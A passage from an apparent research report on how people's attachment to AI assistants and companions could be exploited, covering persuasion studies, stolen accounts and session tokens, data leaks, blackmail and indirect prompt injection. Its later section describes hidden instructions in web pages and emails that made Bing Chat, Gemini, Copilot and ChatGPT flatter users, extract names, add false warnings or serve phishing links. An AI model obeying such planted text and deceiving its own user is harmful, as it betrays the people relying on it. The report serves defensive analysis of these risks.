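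The trial gives little support to the idea that familiarity itself persuades. The open conversation with a chatbot inside a survey was far more effective than the hints from the assistant that participants had used for twelve weeks. But the two also differed in how much they argued, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of familiarity. A smaller experiment in the third week showed that the familiar assistant could persuade people when they discussed the relevant subject with it. The researchers paid participants to talk to it about social media, and a version instructed to be positive shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. More than half of that shift remained three weeks later. People who trusted the platform before the hints began moved somewhat more than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

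Users in the hinting group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to go on using it. Velez and colleagues point out that this would deter a company, which loses customers if it manipulates them too obviously. A criminal who expects to lose access to the account within days anyway could raise the subject directly without worrying about driving users away, and the experiment suggests that this would work better.

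Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested direct appeals for money. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation, which typically lasted ten minutes. Each person talked to an AI, to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or to an AI about an unrelated subject. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

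The AI did this with strangers, mainly by explaining what a donation would accomplish. In related experiments on political views, it beat champion debaters, but only because it could supply more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

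A false but detailed case for moving the widower's savings might therefore work as well from a new chatbot as from the one he loves. But participants were giving away a small sum they had just received, to a charity they had probably heard of, so their choices are not a guide to what people would do with a pension. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom the listener already knows and trusts. The widower's daughter might still be more persuasive than his assistant.

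When the researchers offered the same people another pound about four and a half months later, the effect on donations had disappeared. That limits what a charity or political campaign can expect from one conversation, but it would matter little to a fraudster, because the victim would already have sent the money before regretting it.

### Whether closeness makes people comply

Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing compliance within an established relationship. After the fifth day, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered ideas, some of them impossible. The researchers led participants to believe that part of their pay depended on giving plausible answers. People whose AI remembered them, or had their profile, accepted no more of the impossible ideas than people whose AI knew nothing about them. The group whose AI had a memory did accept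 slightly more of the plausible ideas. This result is exploratory and needs confirmation, but it could somewhat encourage attackers, since a good fraud looks plausible.

However, the experiment varied how much the AI knew about the user, not how close the user felt to it, and all three groups grew closer to the AI at about the same rate. The task therefore cannot show whether closeness makes people more compliant. It shows only that the AI's knowledge of users did not make them accept obvious nonsense.

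The same study found a less direct way regular use might help an attacker. By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. In two of the three groups, comfort with asking people had fallen since the start. Someone who consults only an assistant gives friends no chance to recognise a bad idea. But every group used an AI, so the study has no comparison with people who went without one, and five days is a short time for people to change whom they turn to.

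Kirk and colleagues measured reliance, meaning whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. The warm versions raised reliance by less than 3 points out of 100, about half their effect on sadness at parting. Personal conversations raised it by almost 9 points compared with political ones. Of the results here, these come closest to evidence that an emotional bond and a willingness to take advice grow together. But Kirk and colleagues count reliance as a marker of attachment, so the results cannot also show that attachment causes reliance. Reliance was also self-reported, and acting on advice one has sought is different from granting an unexpected request.

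The table sets out what each experiment measured. "Bond" includes weaker feelings, such as closeness, that fall short of attachment.

| Experiment | Contact | Knew it was an AI? | Bond | Trust or reliance | Action or change of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | 7 days | No | Felt connection | Trust scales | Installing an app |
| Zhan and colleagues | One session | Yes | Not measured | Trust and perceived risk | Revealing personal details |
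| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Yes | Closeness | Willingness to take advice | Accepting impossible ideas |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Yes | Sadness at parting, goodbyes | Reported reliance | No test of a request |
| Velez and colleagues | 12 weeks | Yes | Not measured | Trust in the platform | Change of opinion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 10 minutes | Not told | Not measured | Ratings of the partner | Donating part of £1 |

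The experiments that most clearly measured what people did involved strangers or new acquaintances, and the one with the clearest evidence of attachment did not test a request. The early steps from attachment to loss have reasonable support: people who use an assistant regularly feel closer to it and tell it more. There is some evidence that warmth increases trust, although the strongest comes from 22 people who thought they were talking to a human. None of these studies measured whether an attached user is more likely to grant a request than an unattached user who trusts the same assistant, or whether any such effect persists when the user stands to lose something by complying or when the request is out of character.

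Someone who has talked to an assistant every night for a year knows how it usually behaves, and might notice a strange request sooner than a newcomer would. But attachment could also lead the same person to excuse the request, as many of the romance fraud victims in Whitty's interviews excused their supposed lovers.

### What a better test would need

A proper test would have to establish that its participants were attached, and seven days of compulsory messaging would not be enough for that. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) recommends running the study until the novelty wears off, perhaps for months, keeping a record of contact, asking participants how important the relationship is to them, and interrupting it, for example with a planned outage.

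Researchers could then have each person's own assistant make a harmless request, such as installing an app or sharing a document, and have an unfamiliar assistant make the same request of a comparable group. To separate attachment from trust, they would need to include people who rely on an assistant for work but aren't attached to it. Researchers cannot assign people to become attached, but Kirk and colleagues have shown that it is possible to make a chatbot warmer and increase users' sadness at parting from it. Adding a request at the end of such a trial would show whether compliance also increased.

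Experiments could also test emotional pressure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,161 people talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Depending on the group, the chatbot might reply normally, claim that it existed only for the user, or try to stop the user from leaving. Fifteen minutes is too short for attachment to form, but repeating the experiment with long-term users would show whether they find such appeals harder to refuse.

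Even in a good experiment, researchers cannot test the most harmful requests, such as asking lonely people to hand over their savings or passwords. Experiments with small requests can show whether attachment increases compliance at all, but evidence about large requests will have to come mainly from real attacks. Investigators of those attacks seldom know how the victim felt about the assistant beforehand.

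## Account takeover and stolen conversations

Criminals already steal logins to AI assistants in large numbers, and several companion apps have exposed their users' conversations to outsiders. After a theft, the victim's attachment to the assistant affects how much they have confided and what the thief can threaten to take away, though neither kind of theft depends on that attachment.

What the thief can do depends on the way in.

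| Way in | Read | Speak as the assistant | Delete or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused or stolen password | Yes | Indirectly, by changing the assistant's instructions or memory | Yes, unless the service first asks for stronger proof of identity (step-up authentication) |
| Stolen session token | Yes, until it expires or the deployer cancels it | Indirectly, in the same way | Yes, with the same exception |
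| A partner's or relative's access to the device | Yes | Indirectly, in the same way | Yes |
| Malicious browser extension | Whatever appears in that browser | Directly, by changing the text on the screen | Possibly, by acting as the user |
| Flaw in a companion app | Often | Sometimes | If the flaw exposes a session token |
| Unprotected server | Yes, for many users at once | Only if the server accepts changes | Only if the server accepts changes |
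| Files copied from an assistant that runs on the user's computer | Yes | Only through a copy of the assistant | No |

### Passwords and session tokens

The simplest takeovers exploit reused passwords. If one site leaks its password list, criminals can try the same email addresses and passwords on other sites. A second check at login, such as a code sent to the user's phone, stops most of these attempts.

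Infostealers get around the second check by stealing session tokens. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* explains that a site issues a session token once a user has passed every check, so the user doesn't have to repeat them at each click. If a thief copies the token into another browser, the site treats the thief as already logged in.

SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) describes how the trade in stolen logins works. Operators spread infostealers through pirated software, malicious adverts and fake CAPTCHA pages, without choosing their victims. They bundle everything they steal from one computer into a log and sell the logs in bulk, and buyers search them for whatever they want. People can also lose a login through somebody else's mistake, such as a relative downloading an infected program on a shared computer.

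SOCRadar, a security company, found more than 3.1 million OpenAI credentials in logs from 2025. This can't be read as the number of ChatGPT users affected, because the count includes developers' accounts and the logs came from roughly 704,000 infected machines, so many people probably appear more than once. IBM's *Cyberthreats in 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure of more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials for sale in 2025. According to TechRadar's *Over 100,000 ChatGPT accounts stolen and sold on dark web*, another company, Group-IB, had found 101,134 in the year to May 2023. The three companies searched different material, so these figures can't show how fast the trade is growing.

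Logins to companion apps turn up in the same logs. On 2 August 2026 a Telegram channel gave away logs from 5,871 infected machines, as sellers do to attract subscribers. Okta, which sells login security, found 38 session tokens for Character.ai on 34 of the machines. Of these tokens, 31 had not expired, compared with 164 of 561 for Anthropic, though an unexpired token may still fail if the service has cancelled it. Okta also found software that picks out logins to AI services. A gang looking for attached users could narrow its search by starting with people who have companion accounts.

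Infostealers mostly infect Windows computers, which made up more than 98% of the machines in SOCRadar's data. This malware probably won't reach the widower if he talks to his assistant only on a tablet, but it may if he once logged in on a family computer where his grandson downloads games.

### What thieves have done with stolen accounts

In late August 2026 Anthropic emailed some Claude users to warn them that a thief had copied their login sessions with infostealers. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) reproduces part of the email. The thief had been using up the victims' paid allowances, and Anthropic told them that a likely sign of this was an allowance that refilled and drained while they were away. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. Malwarebytes thinks the thief probably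 wanted free use of the model, but notes that data in the accounts could also help with fraud.

Some criminals steal AI accounts to use the computing power. According to Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026), criminals have traded stolen chatbot logins since late 2022, and one group sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's AI account in two minutes. A lonely person's free account is worth little to these thieves, but anyone who buys a login for the computing power also gets the account's conversations.

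A thief who logs in as the widower can change the instructions that shape the assistant's replies, but can't write the replies directly. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, tested this with ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, a setting that adds the user's standing requests to every message. In June 2025, anyone with access to an account could change these instructions. ChatGPT sent no alert, even if the change came from another continent, and the user could see the instructions only by opening the settings.

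The researchers used Custom Instructions to make ChatGPT write insecure code. Seven of eight participants with programming and security experience did not notice the flaws. In a second test, which used a malicious browser extension, ten of 13 participants noticed nothing. Such an extension can rewrite ChatGPT's answers before the user reads them, so it gives an attacker more direct control than a stolen password does, though only in the browser where the victim has installed it. These participants were looking at code from a tool, so the result may not hold for people who know their assistant's manner well.

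Some people already let an AI partner influence how they deal with outsiders. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), which is based on interviews with 17 people, reports that some candidates for interview asked their AI partners whether to take part, and several then declined. They risked little by declining, and they had asked for the advice. But a thief who controlled the assistant's instructions could exploit the same habit to discourage a user from asking family or a bank for help.

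### The theft of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can act on the user's behalf. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a security company that tracks infostealers, found that malware had copied one user's OpenClaw files. The malware took OpenClaw's folder in a broad sweep for files and folders whose names suggested they might hold secrets, and it had no component designed to target OpenClaw.

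One stolen file contained the user's email address and a gateway token, a code that lets other programs connect to the assistant. A thief could have used the token to control the assistant remotely, but only if the user's computer accepted such connections from the internet. Another file held the private key that the user's device uses to prove its identity. Hudson Rock warns that a thief could use this key to pass OpenClaw's check for trusted devices and might reach encrypted logs or linked online services.

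The malware also took the assistant's personality file, soul.md, and its memory files. The personality file contained an instruction to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. Hudson Rock expects that the memory files held daily logs of the user's activities, private messages and calendar entries.

Hudson Rock published images of the stolen files, so the theft is well documented. The company inferred what could follow from the theft, partly with its own AI system, and does not report that the thief used the files. It also gives no sign that the owner was attached to the assistant.

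Even so, the theft shows how easily an outsider can obtain the parts of an assistant that a user would recognise. ChatGPT and Replika store a user's memories on the deployer's servers, so a thief normally has to break into the account or the server to reach them. OpenClaw stores the assistant's personality and memories in ordinary files on the computer it runs on. Anyone who copies these files and connects them to the same language model could probably build a close imitation with the same memories. The original would keep working, so its owner might never find out.

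### Partners and relatives

A person who lives with the user can often get into the user's account without malware. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) points out that passwords and login codes are designed to stop attackers who are more distant from the victim than a partner usually is. The second login check usually relies on the user's phone, which a partner can pick up, and many phones show incoming messages on the locked screen. Even a passkey, which replaces the password with a key stored on the user's device, does little to stop someone who can unlock that device.

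*The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2020) examined advice on internet forums about infidelity. Some posters waited until a partner was asleep to get into their devices. Others recommended persuading the partner that couples should have full access to each other's devices and accounts. Some partners who agreed were still sharing everything months or years later.

In Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me*, two women describe reading their boyfriends' ChatGPT histories. Lindsey Hall had borrowed her boyfriend's computer to finish an email when she saw a conversation title about relationship problems. She opened the conversation and found nearly two months of his doubts about her looks, her past and whether he loved her. The other woman, whom the article calls Claire, logged in with a password her boyfriend had once given her to organise his inbox,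 and found him asking how to explain their breakup. She had not expected anything so personal, because she used ChatGPT mainly for homework and did not think of it as a diary.

Both women only read the conversations, but an intimate attacker can also change settings, as the threat model in *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) assumes. This takes no technical skill. An abusive partner could learn from the conversations that the user planned to leave, then change the assistant's instructions to make it advise against leaving, or delete the assistant as a punishment. The deployer would see nothing unusual, because all of this would happen on the user's own phone in the user's home.

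Relatives of older people are in a similar position. The widower's daughter may have set up his account, and if so she probably knows the password. She might read his conversations because she is worried about his pills, and find everything he has said about their quarrel. A dishonest relative or carer with the same access could learn where he keeps his savings and whom he distrusts.

### A chat window open to other apps

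Brigham and colleagues counted what companion apps collect but did not test how well the apps protect it. In March 2026, Oversecured, a company that sells security scans of mobile apps, tested 17 Android companion apps. It found 14 critical flaws and 311 serious ones, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (2026). Ten of the apps gave an attacker some route to stored conversations.

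The flaw most relevant to attachment let an outsider write in the chat as well as read it. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes a companion app with a choice of voices. One of the app's screens accepted web content from any other app on the phone and ran it as if it were its own. A malicious app could read the conversation, add messages to it, or display a form asking for personal details, all in the window where the user expected the companion. SecurityBrief UK describes what seems to be the same app and reports more than 10 million downloads.

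Most attacks through an assistant depend on the language model's cooperation, and the model may refuse. Here the attacker would write straight to the screen, so the model's safeguards would not apply. The message would also appear while the user was already reading. However, the victim would first have to install the malicious app, and a message that did not fit the conversation might look like a fault.

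Oversecured withheld the apps' names because their developers had not yet fixed the flaws, so outsiders cannot check the findings. The company assigned the severity ratings itself. It showed what an attacker could do but did not report that anyone had done it.

Other flaws found in the audit gave access only to data. One app with more than 50 million installs used advertising software that could let a malicious advert search the database of conversations without the victim installing anything else. Anyone who downloaded another app could extract the keys to its developer's OpenAI and Google Cloud accounts. The Google key gave access to the developer's billing system, and Oversecured warns that it might also have exposed conversations if the developer stored them in the same place.

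Many of these apps are wrappers, in which a small company adds a personality and a payment system to a model made by OpenAI, Google or another large developer. All the flaws Oversecured found were in the wrappers. Users who trust an app because it runs on a well-known model are relying on the model's developer, which does not control how the app stores their conversations.

### Leaks from companion apps and toys

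Many leaks require no break-in because the company has left its data unprotected. In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found an unprotected server carrying live conversations for two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* reports that the server exposed 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 people. The exposed data did not include names or email addresses, but it did include IP addresses, which can help identify someone when combined with other leaks. Nobody knows whether criminals found the server before its owner closed it in September.

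The server also held purchase records. According to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* (2025), some users had spent thousands of dollars on their virtual partners. A criminal could use these records, unlike an ordinary stolen password, to find people who had both money and a strong bond with a companion.

Another leak exposed details that would help someone imitate an assistant. A researcher told 404 Media, a technology news site, that he had accessed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app built on other companies' models. He analysed a sample of 60,000 users, whose files contained complete conversations, the settings they had chosen and the names they had given the chatbot.

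General AI services have had similar lapses. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Cybernews found more than 144,000 chat logs in an open storage area belonging to 302.ai. Again, no one has confirmed that criminals took the data.

AI toys have exposed children's conversations too. Bondu sells a soft toy that talks to children using AI. In January 2026, two researchers found that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to the company's web console and read about 50,000 conversations. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that the console also showed names, birth dates and family details. Bondu quickly shut the console down and said it had found no sign that anyone other than the researchers had exploited the flaw.

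Outsiders could read conversations through the Bondu console, but with an earlier toy, a talking doll called My Friend Cayla, they could speak to the child. In 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council showed that anyone within Bluetooth range could connect a phone to the doll, listen to the child and reply through it. Germany's telecommunications regulator banned the doll the next year as a concealed listening device. A stranger had to be nearby to use it, so could not attack thousands of children at once. But the child would have heard the stranger's words coming from a familiar toy, and young children are unlikely to suspect an impostor.

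Conversations can also pass to a new company legally. Bradbury (2026), in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*, reports that adults' chat histories will go to the buyer of Character.AI if a court approves the sale. Those users will then depend on the security of a company they did not choose.

### Blackmail

The most obvious use of stolen conversations is blackmail. The clearest candidate for a real case is the breach of Muah.ai, a website that offers AI sexual partners. In September 2024 a hacker obtained 1.9 million email addresses along with the prompts users had written, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach*. Many prompts were sexual, and many described the abuse of children. People who had written prompts about child abuse would have had strong reasons to pay a blackmailer rather than go to the police.

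Reports of extortion followed within weeks, but they offer little evidence. Deccan Herald attributes the claim to a single social media account. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* mentions reports of active attempts, but leaves open whether the blackmailers knew what their victims had written or had only their email addresses. The difference matters because anyone with a list of addresses can send a vague threat to all of them and hope that some recipients feel guilty. Such a fraud exploits the news of the breach and would work much the same if the conversations had never leaked.

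A more recent breach exposed material that criminals could use to make specific threats. In April 2026, someone posted data from about 106,000 accounts at MyLovely.ai, another AI girlfriend site, on a criminal forum. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* describes explicit prompts that criminals could match to individual users and warns those users to expect blackmail, which is a reasonable prediction.

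The best-documented precedent comes from human psychotherapy. In 2020 a blackmailer held therapists' notes on the patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. The company refused to pay a ransom, so the blackmailer wrote to patients and demanded about €200 in bitcoin, rising to €500 for those who delayed. Oversecured puts the number of patients whose notes were stolen at 33,000. In 2024 a Finnish court convicted a man of the break-in and of thousands of extortion attempts.

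The Vastaamo case shows that one criminal can blackmail thousands of people individually over what they have said in confidence. The blackmailer needs the secrets, the person's identity and a way to reach them, and Vastaamo's files had all three. The Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat server lacked names and email addresses, which would have made blackmail harder, while the Muah.ai data paired each prompt with an email address. A thief who takes over a single account usually gets all three, because the account contains both the conversations and the user's email address.

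The threat to the patients did not depend on their feelings about their therapists. Likewise, a blackmailer who has the widower's transcripts can threaten him whether or not he loves his assistant. Attachment matters earlier, because it gives people a reason to confide more over a longer time. In some cases the relationship is itself the secret. Several people who considered taking part in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* felt ashamed or uncomfortable talking about their AI partners, so a threat to reveal that the conversations exist could be enough to blackmail them.

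### Fraud fitted to a known fear

A fraudster can also use stolen conversations without revealing the theft. For example, someone could call the widower, claim to be his daughter's lawyer, and say that she is in trouble but too proud to ask him for help. Frauds about relatives in distress are already common, but this caller would know the daughter's name, what the quarrel was about and that the widower regrets it. The widower would have no reason to connect any of this with his assistant.

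WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, expects criminals to use data from AI companions for identity fraud and to turn users' photographs and voice recordings into fakes for sexual blackmail. It cites no cases. Such cases would be hard to find because victims of a convincing scam call seldom learn where the caller got the details, and the police may not think to ask about a chatbot.

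Even an expired login token can identify a person and a service they use. Okta found that 17.7% of one common type of token in its sample contained a readable name, telephone number or email address. A criminal with such a token could send the person a false security warning in the name of the company that runs the service.

Stolen conversations may help fraudsters more in choosing victims than in inventing better stories, since personal knowledge gave the AI tested by Akbulut and colleagues little advantage in getting its ideas accepted. Romance-baiting gangs use early chats to filter their targets, and transcripts could let them skip that step. Reading millions of messages used to take too long to be worthwhile, but a language model can now sort them. Malwarebytes lists analyzing stolen data among the things thieves could do with hijacked Claude accounts.

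### Threats to delete or copy a companion

Unlike blackmail and ordinary fraud, the third use depends on the user's attachment to the assistant. A criminal could threaten to delete the assistant unless the user pays, or could copy it and threaten to mistreat the copy. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, argue that the second threat is possible because companions are digital and can be copied. An extortionist could subject copies to simulated torture and show the user the results. They think this could be "devastatingly effective", but their only example comes from a 2010 story by Ted Chiang. No such demand appears in the reports of the thefts and leaks described above, though a victim might well be too embarrassed to report one.

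Some users care about a companion's welfare. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who had read that deleting an account would erase the companion and their whole history together. The user knew it was a program but refused to take the risk: "I care what happens to my friend." The same user worried about who would look after the companion if they could no longer talk to it. Someone who feels like this might pay to prevent the companion's deletion, and perhaps to protect a copy. It is much less clear that the widower would pay to protect a copy, because although he would miss the name and voice, he may not believe that a copy on a stranger's computer could suffer.

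A criminal who threatens deletion has to keep control of the account until the victim pays. The victim can contact the deployer, which may be able to lock the criminal out and restore anything deleted. This gives users of large services some protection, but users of a small app with no working support desk may have nobody to ask. If the assistant runs on the user's own computer, a criminal could use malware to encrypt its files and demand payment for the key, as in ransomware attacks on family photographs. A user with a recent backup could restore the files instead of paying.

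Once a thief has copied an assistant's personality and memory files, the deployer cannot undo it. Changing the password or restoring a backup does not remove the thief's copy, and every backup is one more copy that someone could steal. The thief could also threaten to publish the copy and let strangers question it about its owner. This threat would work even on people who are sure that a program cannot be hurt, because the copy could reveal their secrets.

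## Prompt injection that makes the assistant deceive its own user

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page, email or document that the assistant reads. The assistant may follow them even when they tell it to deceive its user. Unlike account takeover, this attack does not require a password, a session token or the victim's device.

### Why a model obeys an email

An email program normally keeps its commands, which are part of its code, separate from messages, which are data it stores and displays. A language model receives one long text containing the deployer's instructions, the persona, the conversation so far, the user's latest request, and the email the user wants it to summarise. Training has made the model good at following instructions in text, and an instruction in the email can have the same effect as one from the user.

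Developers label the text a model reads to show where each piece comes from. OpenAI published a format for this in 2023, and its developers hoped it would eventually solve prompt injection, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. But a model only learns a tendency to respect such labels, and nothing forces it to do so every time. *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Boero, 2026), which drew on conversations with five security experts in October 2026, reported that even the best models could not yet fend off these attacks.

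*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page has the right to decide what the page says, but not what a visitor's assistant does. An injection works when the assistant treats authority over the page as authority over its own actions.

The attacker controls only the planted text, and usually can't see the conversation or choose when the assistant reads the text. The attacker can hide the text from people, for instance by making it white on a white background or setting its font size to zero. If the text is in an email, the user sees an ordinary message, but the assistant may also receive the hidden words.

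Some injections give the assistant a sentence to repeat. Others give it a goal, such as finding out the user's name, and let it choose the wording. An attacker who sets a goal does not have to imitate the user's assistant, because the assistant itself writes the message in its usual style and can see what the user just said.

### Bing Chat in 2023

Greshake and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the browser if the user allowed it. The researchers hid instructions in web pages stored on their own computer, opened the chat beside them, and played the user.

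In one session the "user" asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day and what they did for a living. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it said it was pleased to be trusted with it and offered a link to a secret online community. The link contained the name, so an attacker could have collected it from anyone who clicked. The hidden instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but they did not suggest how, so Bing Chat came up with the small talk and flattery itself. If the user would not give a name at first, it could ask again later.

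Another injection told Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won a gift card and needed to verify their account. The chatbot added a time limit to the offer without being told to. In the demonstrations Vice describes, it also asked for an email address and credit card details, supposedly to place an order.

In another test, the researchers instructed Bing Chat not to use The New York Times as a source. When they asked about the newspaper, it replied that the paper had lost its credibility, and in one session it cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge. An attacker could try the same method to make an assistant disparage whoever the victim might ask for a second opinion, such as their bank or a daughter who is likely to recognise a fraud.

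These were all tests. Greshake and colleagues did not try the attack on real users or measure a success rate, and they noted that the model's attempts at persuasion were sometimes blatant. They reported the weakness to Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action and that the technique worked only in a preview version of its browser.

### False warnings in email summaries

Later demonstrations used emails instead of web pages. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding weaknesses in AI systems. The researcher hid an instruction in an email, telling Google's assistant, Gemini, to add a warning to its summary. The warning told the user that their Gmail password had been compromised and gave a telephone number to call. The email showed only a blank space where the instruction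 was.

This too was a test. Google had already introduced protections against similar attacks, but the technique still worked when Figueroa published it. Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in a real attack, according to TechBriefly (2025). That September, the security company FireTail told Google about a related method that hides instructions in invisible characters. Google classified it as social engineering and declined to fix it, BeyondMachines reports.

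*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports an August 2026 test by Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built an email summariser without safeguards and sent it an invoice email with a hidden false amount and date. All ten summaries gave the false date and the false amount, which was more than five times the real one, and none mentioned that the email contained conflicting figures. The same email without the hidden text produced ten correct summaries.

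Gibney deliberately chose the weakest possible design, used a single email, and turned off the randomness that normally varies a model's answers, so the result doesn't indicate how often the attack would succeed against a commercial product. It does show that a user who reads only the summary may see no sign that anything is wrong.

### Assistants as personalised phishers

Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* demonstrates two versions of an attack that comes closer to deception tailored to one person. In January 2026 the security company reported to Microsoft and OpenAI that hidden text in a document or email could make both Copilot, Microsoft's current assistant, and ChatGPT deceive their users.

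In the first attack, the instructions told the assistant to build a fake web page to match whatever the user wanted. When the researchers, acting as the user, asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon, the assistant said the answer was ready and gave them a link. The link downloaded a page that looked like a shop's checkout. It asked for a password, a postal address and credit card details, and sent whatever the user typed to a server that the researchers controlled. A request for help with banking could have produced a fake bank page.

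In the second version, the assistant put what it already knew about the user into a file that sent the information to the server when the user opened it. The information included the user's home address and the time they usually came home from a café. That would be useful to a burglar as well as a fraudster, particularly if the user lives alone.

Microsoft passed the report to the product team. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme marked it "Not Applicable" because Radware had not shown how the attack differed from other cases of persuading a victim to open a malicious file. When Radware later repeated the tests, neither attack worked on either assistant. The two companies had probably blocked these specific attacks, though not necessarily every variation.

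In May 2026 the security company Permiso tested a different attack on ChatGPT by adding text to a web page and asking ChatGPT to summarise the page. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) reports that the answer could then contain working phishing links, false security alerts and QR codes. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the attack used ChatGPT's trusted interface to deliver the lure, without breaking into ChatGPT itself. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since fixed this.

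### What criminals have sent

Criminals have also sent such messages. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts aimed at AI assistants inside harmless-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts a campaign that Barracuda described in October 2026, with one lure for the human and another for the assistant. The human saw an attachment with a password. If they ignored it, the hidden text could make their assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) notes that a tool the user trusts could in this way recommend a message they had sensibly ignored.

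Another real email told the assistant to add a false priority to its summary, which was to change a supplier's payment details. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a similar campaign from 22 October. Attackers sent false invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, with invisible instructions for any assistant that summarised or acted on the recipients' email.

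A hidden instruction in a criminal's email is evidence of an attempt, but it does not establish that an assistant obeyed it or that anyone lost money. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was. Most criminals who use the technique seem to target AI security tools rather than users' assistants. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the injections their company had seen in real attacks were meant to make these tools pass a malicious message as harmless. When Microsoft (2026) searched for injections written in invisible characters, it instead found ordinary financial phishing that used the characters to get past filters.

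Attackers who target a user's assistant by email mainly want company payments. None of their emails is designed to exploit a user's affection for the assistant, and neither are the laboratory demonstrations, which rely on the user's trust that the assistant is competent.

### Acting and persuading

Suppose the widower connects his assistant to his email, and a fraudster sends him a message with a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward his bank statements to the sender. The deployer can prevent this by not letting the assistant send email, or by making it ask the widower first. If he is asked whether to send his statements to a stranger, he has a good chance of stopping the attack.

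The instruction might instead tell the assistant to warn him that his savings are in danger and that he should call a certain number. The assistant only has to write a reply, and a deployer can't remove that ability without removing the assistant. The assistant takes no action that needs his approval, so no approval box appears. He makes the call himself, and if he moves the money, his bank sees the right customer using the right password on his usual device.

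Persuasion can also weaken the controls on an assistant's actions. A confirmation box protects the widower only if he is willing to refuse, and the assistant may have just convinced him that the transfer is urgent. Radware's second attack also combined persuasion with an action by the assistant. The assistant collected the personal information, a step that limits on its access might have prevented, but the attack still needed the user to open the file.

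An attacker may not need to give the assistant an instruction. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) points out that a web page can instead contain false claims, such as a promise of a refund that the seller never intends to pay. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 simulated research tasks in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked them whether to include it in a summary for the user. Without added protection, the models passed on between 62% and 98% of the documents. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may pass on fewer. But defences that look for hidden commands will miss a document that contains none. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Forcepoint researchers similarly altered a summary by forging earlier messages in an email thread. They used no hidden text and nothing that resembled an instruction.

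In ordinary phishing, the user can judge a message knowing that it comes from a stranger. An assistant that presents the stranger's words as its own removes that opportunity. Google and OpenAI still had some reason to treat the reports they rejected as ordinary social engineering, since the user has to believe the message in either case. Radware argued in its reply to OpenAI's programme that the victim starts the conversation, is waiting for an answer, and receives the link from a system they already trust. Radware received no further response.

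### Why a familiar sender is no protection

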